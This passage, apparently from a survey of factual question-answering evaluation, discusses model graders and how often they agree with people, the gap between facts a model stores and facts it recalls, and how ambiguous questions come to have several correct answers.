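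Similarly, Wei and colleagues' grader should accept "San Francisco" when the reference is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks for a city. Incomplete answers are harder to classify. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" is incorrect, but an answer that includes "Malia" and expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as "not attempted".

Other prompts use different criteria. *Cortex* (2026) grades incomplete answers as incorrect and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), an answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference. Under that wording, T5's answer of a launch pad at Kennedy should be marked correct when the reference is "Florida", since it implies the state. *Cortex* requires the answer to give the same information as the reference, so a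 grader could reasonably reject it. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) allows partial credit. Two prompts present the answer and the reference in different orders, each produces a rating of 0, 2 or 4, and the final score is the average rating divided by 4. Scores from different graders are therefore not strictly comparable, even on the same questions.

Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the SimpleQA grading prompt by running the grader ten times on each answer and reading the cases where its verdicts varied most. The grader was inconsistent on approximate numbers, evasive replies and answers with extra information. The original prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 when the reference was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical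 reference, with no leeway for small counts, about 1% for medium quantities and about 5% for very large ones. This change alone raised the overall score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. They also told the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer, and to count a list of guesses as not attempted unless the model settled on one.

Ignoring the extra material leaves it unchecked. When an answer is more specific than the reference, the grader has nothing to check the added detail against, and a confident elaboration can make a wrong answer look right. Of the 86 answers from InstructGPT (with an instruction only) that people rejected in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, 47 contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. Among the automatic graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. This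 is why the InstructGPT grader gave the highest score in the table to a system that people ranked lower.

### How often graders agree with people

Early comparisons favoured trained matchers over counting words. On pairs of answers and references from SQuAD, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM agreed with people 90% of the time, compared with 76% for F1 and 55% for exact match. The exact-match figure is unfairly low because they had left out all the pairs that matched exactly. Ho, Huang and colleagues later compared scoring methods on four reading-comprehension sets in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025). The correlation with human judgments (1 is perfect) was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best model grader. The grader's correlation rose to 0.91 when they left the passage out of its prompt, which is encouraging for closed-book tests, where there is no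 passage. They also found little sign that graders favoured their own answers.

More recent studies mostly report agreement of around 90%. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports 92% for short answers, and *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, reports 92.7%. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol graded four frontier models' answers to questions about obscure facts and agreed with three human annotators on 90.1% to 93.4% of the answers.

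Simple agreement can be misleading. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Thakur and colleagues had nine models answer 400 TriviaQA questions closed-book and compared ways of grading the answers. Individual people agreed with the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time, and exact match agreed with it 26 percentage points less often. The study also reported π, which corrects for chance agreement, meaning how often two judges would agree if they gave each label at its usual rate but ignored the answers. Individual people had a π of 0.96. The best model graders of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models, reached about 0.88, but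 their scores for a model could still differ from the human score by up to five points.

Disagreements between the grader and human annotators distort a model's score when they don't cancel out. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the two disagreed on about 8% of answers, but the share they judged complete differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and the models ranked in the same order. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, they disagreed on 11.7% of answers, and nearly all the disagreements were in the same direction. The grader rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, the model scored 62.1% according to the grader and 72.0% according to people.

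Many of these errors involve incomplete or loosely worded answers, which some graders judge too strictly and others too leniently. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* tended to reject answers that were true but less specific than the reference. Thakur and colleagues' graders were too lenient. For example, a model asked to name five Tudor monarchs might give the last three as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without their numbers. People marked such underspecified answers wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo caught only 34% of them and Llama-3 70B only 23%. Ho and colleagues' best grader was also too lenient about occupations, where its correlation with people fell to 0.35. When a question asked which profession two people shared and the reference was "actor", it accepted a list of five professions. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), which had a separate label for incomplete answers, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet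 agreed 83.9% of the time when "incomplete" was treated as equivalent to "correct", but only 68.7% when it was not.

The "not attempted" label is less reliable too. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that a grader and a person agreed only 84% of the time on whether a model had abstained. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the grader labelled the response an abstention and the person did not. This matters for any test that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions.

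A grader with a low overall error rate can still be wrong about a large share of the answers it rejects. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two of the grades. But when they had a person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the grader rejected 56 of the answers, and 15 of those rejections were mistakes. Those 15 mistakes were 1.5% of all the grades but more than a quarter of the rejections.

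### References that cover only one reading

Better graders can recognize a correct answer worded differently from the reference, but they don't solve the problem of correct answers missing from the references. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, replacing exact match with InstructGPT as a grader cut the number of wrongly rejected answers from 493 to 149, and GPT-4 cut it to 137. But on ambiguous questions and questions with wrong references, these graders did barely better than exact match. For example, the reference answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico is K'iche', when the correct answer is Mestizos. A grader that follows its instructions will reject "Mestizos" because it contradicts the reference.

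A correct answer can also be marked wrong if the references cover only one reading of a question. On the question about the US hockey team's Olympic wins, "1998" is correct for the women's team. But it isn't equivalent to the reference answers for the men's team, "1960" and "1980", so even a perfect judge of equivalence should reject it.

Using a model grader can even shorten the list of reference answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives its grader only one "best answer" for each NQ-open question, on the grounds that the grader can work out equivalent answers. This is reasonable when the other references are different names for the same thing. But for the hockey question it would remove one of the two years, and a model that gave that year would lose a point it would have earned under exact match.

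*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment* allows a grader to overrule the reference using its own knowledge in rare cases. But the grader would then be answering the question closed-book itself, with its own gaps and errors. It would be least reliable on obscure facts, which current tests focus on.

Adding more reference answers helps, mainly by covering different wordings of the same answer. Bulian and colleagues found that the F1 score of one SQuAD system rose from 87.3% with a single reference per question to 95.0% with all available references, about three per question on average. The annotators who wrote these references had all read the same passage, so they had little reason to interpret the question differently.

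## Wrong answers about facts the model has stored

Even with a complete list of reference answers and a perfect grader, a wrong answer would not show that the model lacks the fact. The model may have stored the fact but failed to produce it for that particular question, as BART often did with SQuAD passages it could recite. A right answer is good evidence of stored knowledge if it is hard to guess.

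Developers need to know whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the fact or has stored it but failed to produce it. A missing fact calls for more training text or a larger model, while a stored fact calls for better ways of getting it out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like its training text, and as recalled if the model also produces it in reply to an ordinary question.

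### Ten questions about each fact

Their test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each fact, and an automated check removed facts whose questions were ambiguous. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band. The band appears before Paterson in the article, so a question whose answer is Paterson is "direct" and one whose answer is the band is "reverse".

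Two of the ten tasks test encoding. In one, the model receives the article up to just before Paterson's name, typically about 100 words, and continues it. In the other, it receives the same text with a question in place of the unfinished sentence. Four ordinary closed-book questions test recall. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question in the article's wording and one in more conversational language. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

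Thirteen models responded to each task eight times with thinking and eight times without it. Thinking is intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer, either because its developers trained it to do so or because the prompt asks it to reason step by step. A model grader marked the responses, about 4.5 million in all, and each question q received a grade:

g(q) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

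Partly correct and evasive responses do not count. A model has encoded a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the original context. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions. Calderon and colleagues always measured encoding with the model's thinking turned off, to stop it from working out the answer from other facts.

For an invented example, suppose an article mentions that the first director of the Vellmar Observatory was Ida Kron, and a model produces these results:

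| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Not counted | Grade | Grade with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | not used |
| Answer a question after the article text | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.43 | not used |
| Who was the observatory's first director? (article's wording) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, in conversational wording | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Which observatory had Kron as its first director? (article's wording) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
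| The same, in conversational wording | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The model has encoded the fact, because it could continue the article. Without thinking, it does not know the fact, because it fails both reverse questions. With thinking, it passes all four questions, so the fact's profile for this model is "recall with thinking". If one reverse question had received four correct and four incorrect responses, its grade of 0.5 would have been too low to pass, and the profile would have been "recall failure".

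There are three other profiles. "Direct recall" means the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking. A model that fails both context tasks is classed as an "encoding failure". If it still answers all four questions with thinking, the profile is instead "inference without encoding".

### What the models had encoded

The table gives the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts. The column for encoded facts is the sum of the next three columns, apart from rounding.

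| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
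| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they could not recall a quarter to a third of all the facts even though they had encoded them, and thinking reduced this share to 11% to 12%.

These figures show that right and wrong answers are not equally good evidence of what a model has stored. When GPT-5 knew a fact without thinking, it had almost always encoded it; the exceptions made up 0.2% of all facts. But it had also encoded about seven in eight of the facts it did not know. The smallest Gemma model, by contrast, had failed to encode about six in seven of the facts it did not know. A failure is therefore fairly good evidence that a very small model lacks a Wikipedia fact, but poor evidence that a large one does.

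The Gemma results suggest that larger models both store more facts and are better at recalling the facts they store. Direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues, however, conclude that greater size increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can access. Recall failures did rise, from 13% of all facts to about 32%, but a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, so some increase was inevitable as the models encoded more.

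### Rare facts and reversed questions

WikiProfile suggests that large models now store many rare facts but have trouble recalling them. The obvious explanation for the poor results on such facts in the early frequency studies was that training had failed to store them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% from the least-viewed, a gap of 21 points.

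The direction of the question also matters. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. GPT-5 correctly answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74.0%.

The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse versions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. The multiple-choice results suggest that the fact is stored, but they are weaker evidence that it was learned in both directions. With "Love and Money" among the options, a model can check whether that band's bassist was Paterson, which is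 the direction the article used. It can't do this in the closed-book reverse question because it has to produce the band's name first.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know without it. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, the recall gap between popular and unpopular pages shrank from 21 points to 12.5.

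None of these questions requires several steps of reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider the most likely explanation to be that it helps the model retrieve the fact itself. Thinking could also make the responses more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. But that would not make a model consistently right, and the models trained to think did become more consistent. The Gemma models, which thought only because the prompt asked them to, produced at least one correct answer more often but became less consistent. Models might also deduce the answer from other facts, but thinking corrected wrong answers for no more than about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues admit that this comparison is imperfect, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce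 it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause by replacing a model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of template questions based on Wikidata. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to help. But the filler never fully matched real thinking, and on SimpleQA Verified more than about 2,000 tokens of it made the results worse.

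Real thinking also contains related facts. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The list helped more than filler of the same length. For example, when the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With a list of the earlier kings it correctly named Birendra, and with filler it named the seventh king.

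A model can also generate false facts on the way to an answer. On EntityQuestions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 71.1% of final answers were correct when every checked fact in the thinking was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which accounts for part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

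A model may be able to recall more than its score shows, even when it thinks before answering. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to think, with and without an added instruction to reason step by step. The results indicated that the models did not reason as well as they could on recall questions by default, and that further training could improve their reasoning.

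### One success against four

The contrast between encoding and recall depends partly on how WikiProfile counts them. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each task, with or without the original context. It would count as having encoded 96% of the facts (1 − 0.2²) but as knowing only 41% (0.8⁴).

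The same arithmetic affects the comparison of rare and popular facts. If a model passed each task 85% of the time for popular facts and 75% of the time for rare ones, the gap would be 4 points in encoding and 21 points in knowledge, close to the gaps reported for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures exaggerate the effect because they treat the tasks as independent, when a model that answers one question about a fact is more likely to answer the others. Still, the difference between a 5-point gap and a 21-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks.

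Calderon and colleagues chose the unequal rules deliberately. They argue that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that a model has stored it, whereas a model that knows the fact should still answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes. They also tried stricter thresholds, and the strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts even when practically every counted response had to be correct. This is good support for the encoding figures, but a stricter threshold does not make the two rules more equal.

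Leaving out the reverse questions is a partial remedy. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four closed-book questions for 35% of the facts it had encoded, but failed a direct question for only 17%. About half of its recall failures without thinking therefore come from requiring correct answers to the reverse questions. Wording had no significant effect in any of Calderon and colleagues' 104 comparisons. However, those comparisons used overall success rates, so they would miss cases in which a model fails on one wording for one fact and on the other wording for another.

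This objection affects the benefit of thinking less, because the same four-question rule applies with and without thinking. The published figures for knowledge with thinking are slightly too high, because they still include facts that a model knew without thinking but got wrong with it.

### Whether the context gives the answer away

A hundred words of context might also help a model guess. The text about Love and Money gives the city and year in which the band formed and names the other members, which narrows down who the bassist could be. To reduce this risk, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that were easy to guess from the preceding text, but they did not give the same contexts to a model that had certainly never seen the facts. The closest substitute is the smallest Gemma model, which passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts. The contexts evidently don't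 reveal most answers to a weak model, but GPT-5 is presumably much better at using hints.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much of a hint's effect comes from stored knowledge by giving models only the first token of the correct answer and letting them complete it. Across 16 open models, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on TriviaQA, NQ-open and WebQuestions, excluding one-token answers. The largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, made fewer errors than smaller ones, but the hint still corrected more than 40% of their errors.

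This hint has the same weakness as the Wikipedia context. If the question asks for the host city of the 1900 Olympics and the hint is "P", a model could produce "Paris" without having stored the fact. Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer, and ran each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs for which the model had originally assigned the two tokens about the same probability. The Olympics question might get "P" for Paris in one run and "L" for London in the other. A model that relied only on the hint should complete both with equal confidence.

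The four models in this part of the study were more confident after the correct token for 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would happen if the models recognised the correct beginning for about a fifth to a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. The share may be higher for other questions, because this test covered only those for which the correct beginning was not among the model's own likely choices. The result still suggests that some of the corrected errors are recall failures and some are good guesses, and the same is probably true of the facts that count as encoded in WikiProfile.

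### Looking for the answer inside the model

Other researchers have looked for stored facts without using a revealing context. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. (Three of the researchers later worked on WikiProfile.) For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. They then measured how well different scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones:

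K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

Some of the scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. The researchers had trained the probe on other facts, so it could not have learned these answers itself.

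One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a much higher probability than "Volvo". Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs by the probability of generating each answer, in five by the "True" score, and in all eight by the probe.

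On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the output scores, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. These models are from 2024, and the method takes too much computation to apply easily to larger ones. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that a model lacks a fact, even after it has failed the same question many times.

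### Training that brings facts out

If a model has stored a fact that it can't recall, training on different facts might make it recallable. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning. The model answered questions without thinking, a grader rewarded correct answers, and the training made those answers more likely. Even after the researchers removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 percentage points in the three main models, from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

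Before the training, the researchers had sampled 128 answers to each test question. Of the questions with no correct answer among the 128, the trained models got 6% to 13% right on a single attempt. The training could not have taught the models these facts, so either they had already stored the answers or they had become better at guessing. They may also have learned how detailed the reference answers in Natural Questions tend to be, or which reading of a question those answers tend to follow. That would help explain why the gains were largest on this set, although models trained on one set of questions also improved on others.

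Training can also make recall worse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced one model's exact-match score on TriviaQA from 63.1% to 43.8% but hardly changed its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. Some of the drop may come from correct answers that were worded differently. Fine-tuning probably did not erase the facts, since multiple-choice accuracy held steady.

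In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write out linking facts, which a second, unchanged model then used to answer the question. During training, the first model received a few related facts with each question, but never one that contained the answer. GPT-4o judged that 80% to 96% of the linking facts, depending on the model, could not be derived from the supplied ones, and Ying and colleagues attribute those to the model's parameters. When no facts were supplied, the training raised accuracy from 24.2% to 30.0% on a set of questions that each require combining several facts.

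This is weaker evidence than the experiment by Yang and colleagues that the model had the knowledge before the new training. The model may have invented a linking fact that is absent from the supplied text, or learned it during the new training, which used about 14,000 questions from the same set. Ying and colleagues also blanked out parts of the correct linking facts and asked models to fill them in. The trained model restored the final element, often the one that leads to the answer, in 35.2% of cases, while untrained models with up to 72 billion parameters did so in less than 27%. But the trained model had written these facts itself, which gave it an advantage.

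### Facts that may really be missing

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent and that their results may not hold for other sources. The facts in SimpleQA are more obscure, and the reinforcement learning that worked so well on Natural Questions did not improve accuracy there. Llama 3.1 scored 5.4% before the training and 4.7% after it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model produced correct answers too rarely for the rewards to have an effect. The same result could also occur if a model of this size had never stored most of the facts.

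Larger models seem to have stored some of the facts they get wrong. According to Gekhman and colleagues, thinking nearly doubled the share of SimpleQA Verified questions that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered correctly at least once in many attempts. With up to 100 attempts per question, though, some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses.

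## How one question comes to have several correct answers

A second reading is often hard to see, as with the question about the US hockey team's Olympic wins. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?", a real Google search, has two correct answers, depending on what "come out" means. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. A person who has not read about the film has no reason to expect two dates.

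*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) turned such questions into a task. A system must find every distinct answer that is equally plausible and, for each one, rewrite the question with as few changes as possible so that only that answer is correct. For the film, one rewrite adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other adds "in cinemas". If a question has only one plausible answer, its wording stays the same.

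### Searching Wikipedia for every answer

The dataset for this task, AmbigNQ, contains 14,042 questions from NQ-open. Min and colleagues gave paid workers a search box for English Wikipedia and asked them to find all the plausible answers, whereas annotators for Natural Questions had worked from a single page. Most of the workers ran several searches and read several pages. Two workers worked independently on each development and test question. If their results differed, a third worker checked both lists and could accept them, reject them or combine the valid parts. Each training question had only one worker and no check.

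A question about "the new season" of a television series has a different answer every year. To limit the number of answers, the workers rewrote such a question for at most the three latest seasons before 2018. They could also skip questions that were too subjective or too ambiguous, such as when "the new tax cuts" took effect, so AmbigNQ leaves out some of the most ambiguous searches.

The workers found several answers for 47% of the training questions, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. The training figure is probably lower because one person working alone misses more readings than two. Min and colleagues attribute the gap between development and test questions at least partly to how NQ-open was built. One annotator had looked for a short answer to each development question and five had looked for an answer to each test question, and a question entered NQ-open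 if any of them found one. If each annotator has a 50% chance of finding a short answer to a question, that question has a 50% chance of entering the development set but a 97% chance of entering the test set (1 − 0.5⁵). The test set, on which researchers report their scores, therefore has a larger share of questions that people find hard to answer than the development set does.

### Where the readings come from

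Min and colleagues sorted 100 development items by the source of the ambiguity. The shares add up to more than 100% because an item could belong to several types.

| Type | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event reference | 39% | In which season Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy* | Season 5 (informally); season 7 (legally) |
| Property | 27% | How many episodes season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* has | 25 (without a video extra); 26 (with it) |
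| Entity reference | 23% | How many sacks, a type of tackle in American football, Clay Matthews has in his career | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.); 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| Answer type | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name" | Hillsong Live (the group); Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Time | 13% | When the new season of *Family Guy* comes out | 1 October 2017 (season 16); 25 September 2016 (season 15); 27 September 2015 (season 14) |
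| Several sub-questions | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement | Winston Churchill (prime minister); Victor Hope (viceroy) |

The last two types are clear from the wording. "The new season" depends on the date, and a question about a prime minister and a viceroy asks for two people. The three most common types are harder to spot, since a reader has to know, for example, that two football players are called Clay Matthews, or that the couple in *Grey's Anatomy* married twice. Min and colleagues trained a version of BERT to recognise ambiguous questions from their wording alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common label.

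The claim that the answers are "equally plausible" is more doubtful. A person who asks who "did" a song more likely wants the famous performer than the little-known songwriter. Min and colleagues looked at 15 questions for which their own system gave only one of several reference answers. In four cases that answer was arguably the most likely one, and in the other 11 they saw no good reason to prefer it. The sample is small, but it suggests that most such questions have no obvious favourite answer.

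### How far people agree

Min and colleagues compared two workers' lists by calculating F1 over whole answers instead of words. If one worker lists only 16 November for the film and the other lists both dates, either precision or recall is 1 and the other is 1/2, which gives an F1 of 67 out of 100. The F1 between the two first-stage workers averaged 60.8. In about a quarter of the questions, one worker had missed an answer that the other found or had included an invalid answer.

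Two of the researchers then annotated 50 of the questions that had gone through the checking stage, and their F1 with the workers was 89.0. People therefore seem to agree fairly well on which answers are valid, and to differ mainly in how many they find. The higher F1 is weak evidence that the answers are complete, though, because a reading that nobody thought of does not lower it.

Min and colleagues compared the original NQ-open answers that five annotators had given to each test question. Only 49.2% of pairs matched, which they attribute largely to ambiguity. This figure is much lower than the two F1 scores, but it is not comparable with them because Min and colleagues compared the answers as strings.

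Another of their checks shows that many such mismatches can come from wording or plain error. For 29.4% of the development questions, the NQ-open answer is not among the AmbigNQ answers. In a sample of 50 such questions, 44% of the mismatches came from different versions of the same answer, such as "Gerald Scarfe" and "Gerald Anthony Scarfe" for the artist behind Pink Floyd's *The Wall*. In another 22%, the NQ-open answer was wrong. For example, it gives John Fitch as the first person in the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but he was admitted in 2006, 33 years after Thomas Edison. Only 14% came from questions whose answer depends on the date.

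AmbigNQ also has errors. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, checked its annotations to build a cleaner set of 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigNQ. They found wrong answers, missing readings, and rewrites that were still ambiguous. For example, AmbigNQ dates the filming of the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* to July 1974, a year too late. One rewrite of a question about the girl in ZZ Top's video for "Legs" had three different women as its answer.

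### What the question leaves open

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) define ambiguity more narrowly in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, calling a question underspecified if its interpretation can't be uniquely determined without further context. The question in their title comes from Natural Questions and doesn't specify the championship, the meaning of "richest" or the time. The reference answer is Manchester City, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

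They distinguish four types of gap:

- **A missing component.** "What's the capital?" does not name a country or region.
- **An undetermined word or reference.** A question about when the Giants last reached the playoffs could be about a football team or a baseball team.
- **An undetermined perspective or level of detail.** The First World War could have broken out in a political or a military sense.
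- **An undetermined standard.** A request for the best smartwatches doesn't explain what makes one better than another.

Huang and colleagues needed labelled questions to find a language model that could recognise these gaps. They decided against the labels in AmbigNQ for two reasons. The workers who wrote those labels had applied inconsistent thresholds for what counts as a separate reading. They had also searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, so they recorded much finer distinctions, which take knowledge of the subject to notice. Huang and colleagues instead took 855 questions from three other datasets. They used AmbigNQ only for clear cases in a smaller set of 150 questions, which a researcher trained in formal linguistics checked by hand.

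The contrast between wording and knowledge is less sharp than this suggests. The question about the Giants is ambiguous only to a reader who knows that two teams share the name, and the Clay Matthews question requires the same sort of knowledge. The two approaches differ more in how hard annotators look for a second reading than in what they count as one.

The best classifier, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the labels on 71% of the larger set and 77% of the smaller one. It then marked as underspecified 15.9% of a sample of TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents. Huang and colleagues then rewrote the marked questions to see whether models would answer them better. Because the classifier got roughly a quarter of the two labelled sets wrong, these rates are only rough estimates, and some of its reasons are poor.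 One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier marked it as underspecified because accounts of the father's death differ, but the question has only one reading, and the doubt is about a fact.

One TriviaQA question is defective because its writer evidently confused two pieces of music. It asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". Felix Mendelssohn, the reference answer, wrote the first, and Richard Wagner, the answer that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave, wrote the second.

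### When and where someone asks

Some questions have a single clear meaning for the person asking, but their answer depends on when or where they are asked. Zhang and Choi (2021) studied such questions in *SituatedQA*. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. About 16.5% of NQ-open questions depend on time or place in this way. The *Grey's Anatomy* question is not one of them, since the couple's two weddings are the same whenever and wherever someone asks.

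Natural Questions annotators could answer a time-dependent question with whatever was true that day, so these questions stayed in the dataset. When an answer depended on the country, annotators often disagreed about which country to assume and rejected the question as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi found so few location-dependent questions that they made their own by deleting place names from NQ-open questions. The share of such questions in NQ-open will therefore understate how often the answers to people's searches depend on where they are.

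Annotators sometimes disagreed even under this narrow definition. For instance, they were split on whether the question of when electric trains were introduced is about one country or the whole world. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.62 for time and 0.56 for place.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CondAmbigQA*, extend the idea of a missing context to ambiguity in general, describing each answer as correct under a condition that the question doesn't state. For the question "Who was king of England in 1688?", they give James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. The second answer also requires a condition they don't mention, that the year is counted by the English calendar of the time. William accepted the crown in February 1689 by modern dating, but the English year then began in March, so it was still 1688.

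Li, Li and colleagues also object that AmbigNQ depends on what each worker happened to know. For each of their 200 questions, they fixed a set of 20 Wikipedia passages, had GPT-4o draft the conditions and answers, and had people correct the draft. This took 5 to 7 minutes per question instead of 15 to 20, and all annotators saw the same evidence. But a reading missing from the 20 passages is likely to be missing from the dataset too, so the number of answers depends partly on the search engine.

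### Answers that differ without conflicting

A question can have several correct answers even if it has only one reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered correctly with Rome, Italy or Europe, which all describe the same location. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on whether Georgia means the country or the US state. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) define a question as ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation, so they count only the second question as ambiguous.

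They applied this definition to AmbigNQ by asking whether one reply could include both answers without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. If it could, they treated the answers as belonging to one interpretation. This happens in three situations. The answers may be items on a list, such as the filming locations of the second *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. They may describe the same thing in more or less detail, as when they locate the oldest bristlecone pine by peak, state or country. Or they may be aspects of the same thing, such as the band and the vocalist who perform a song.

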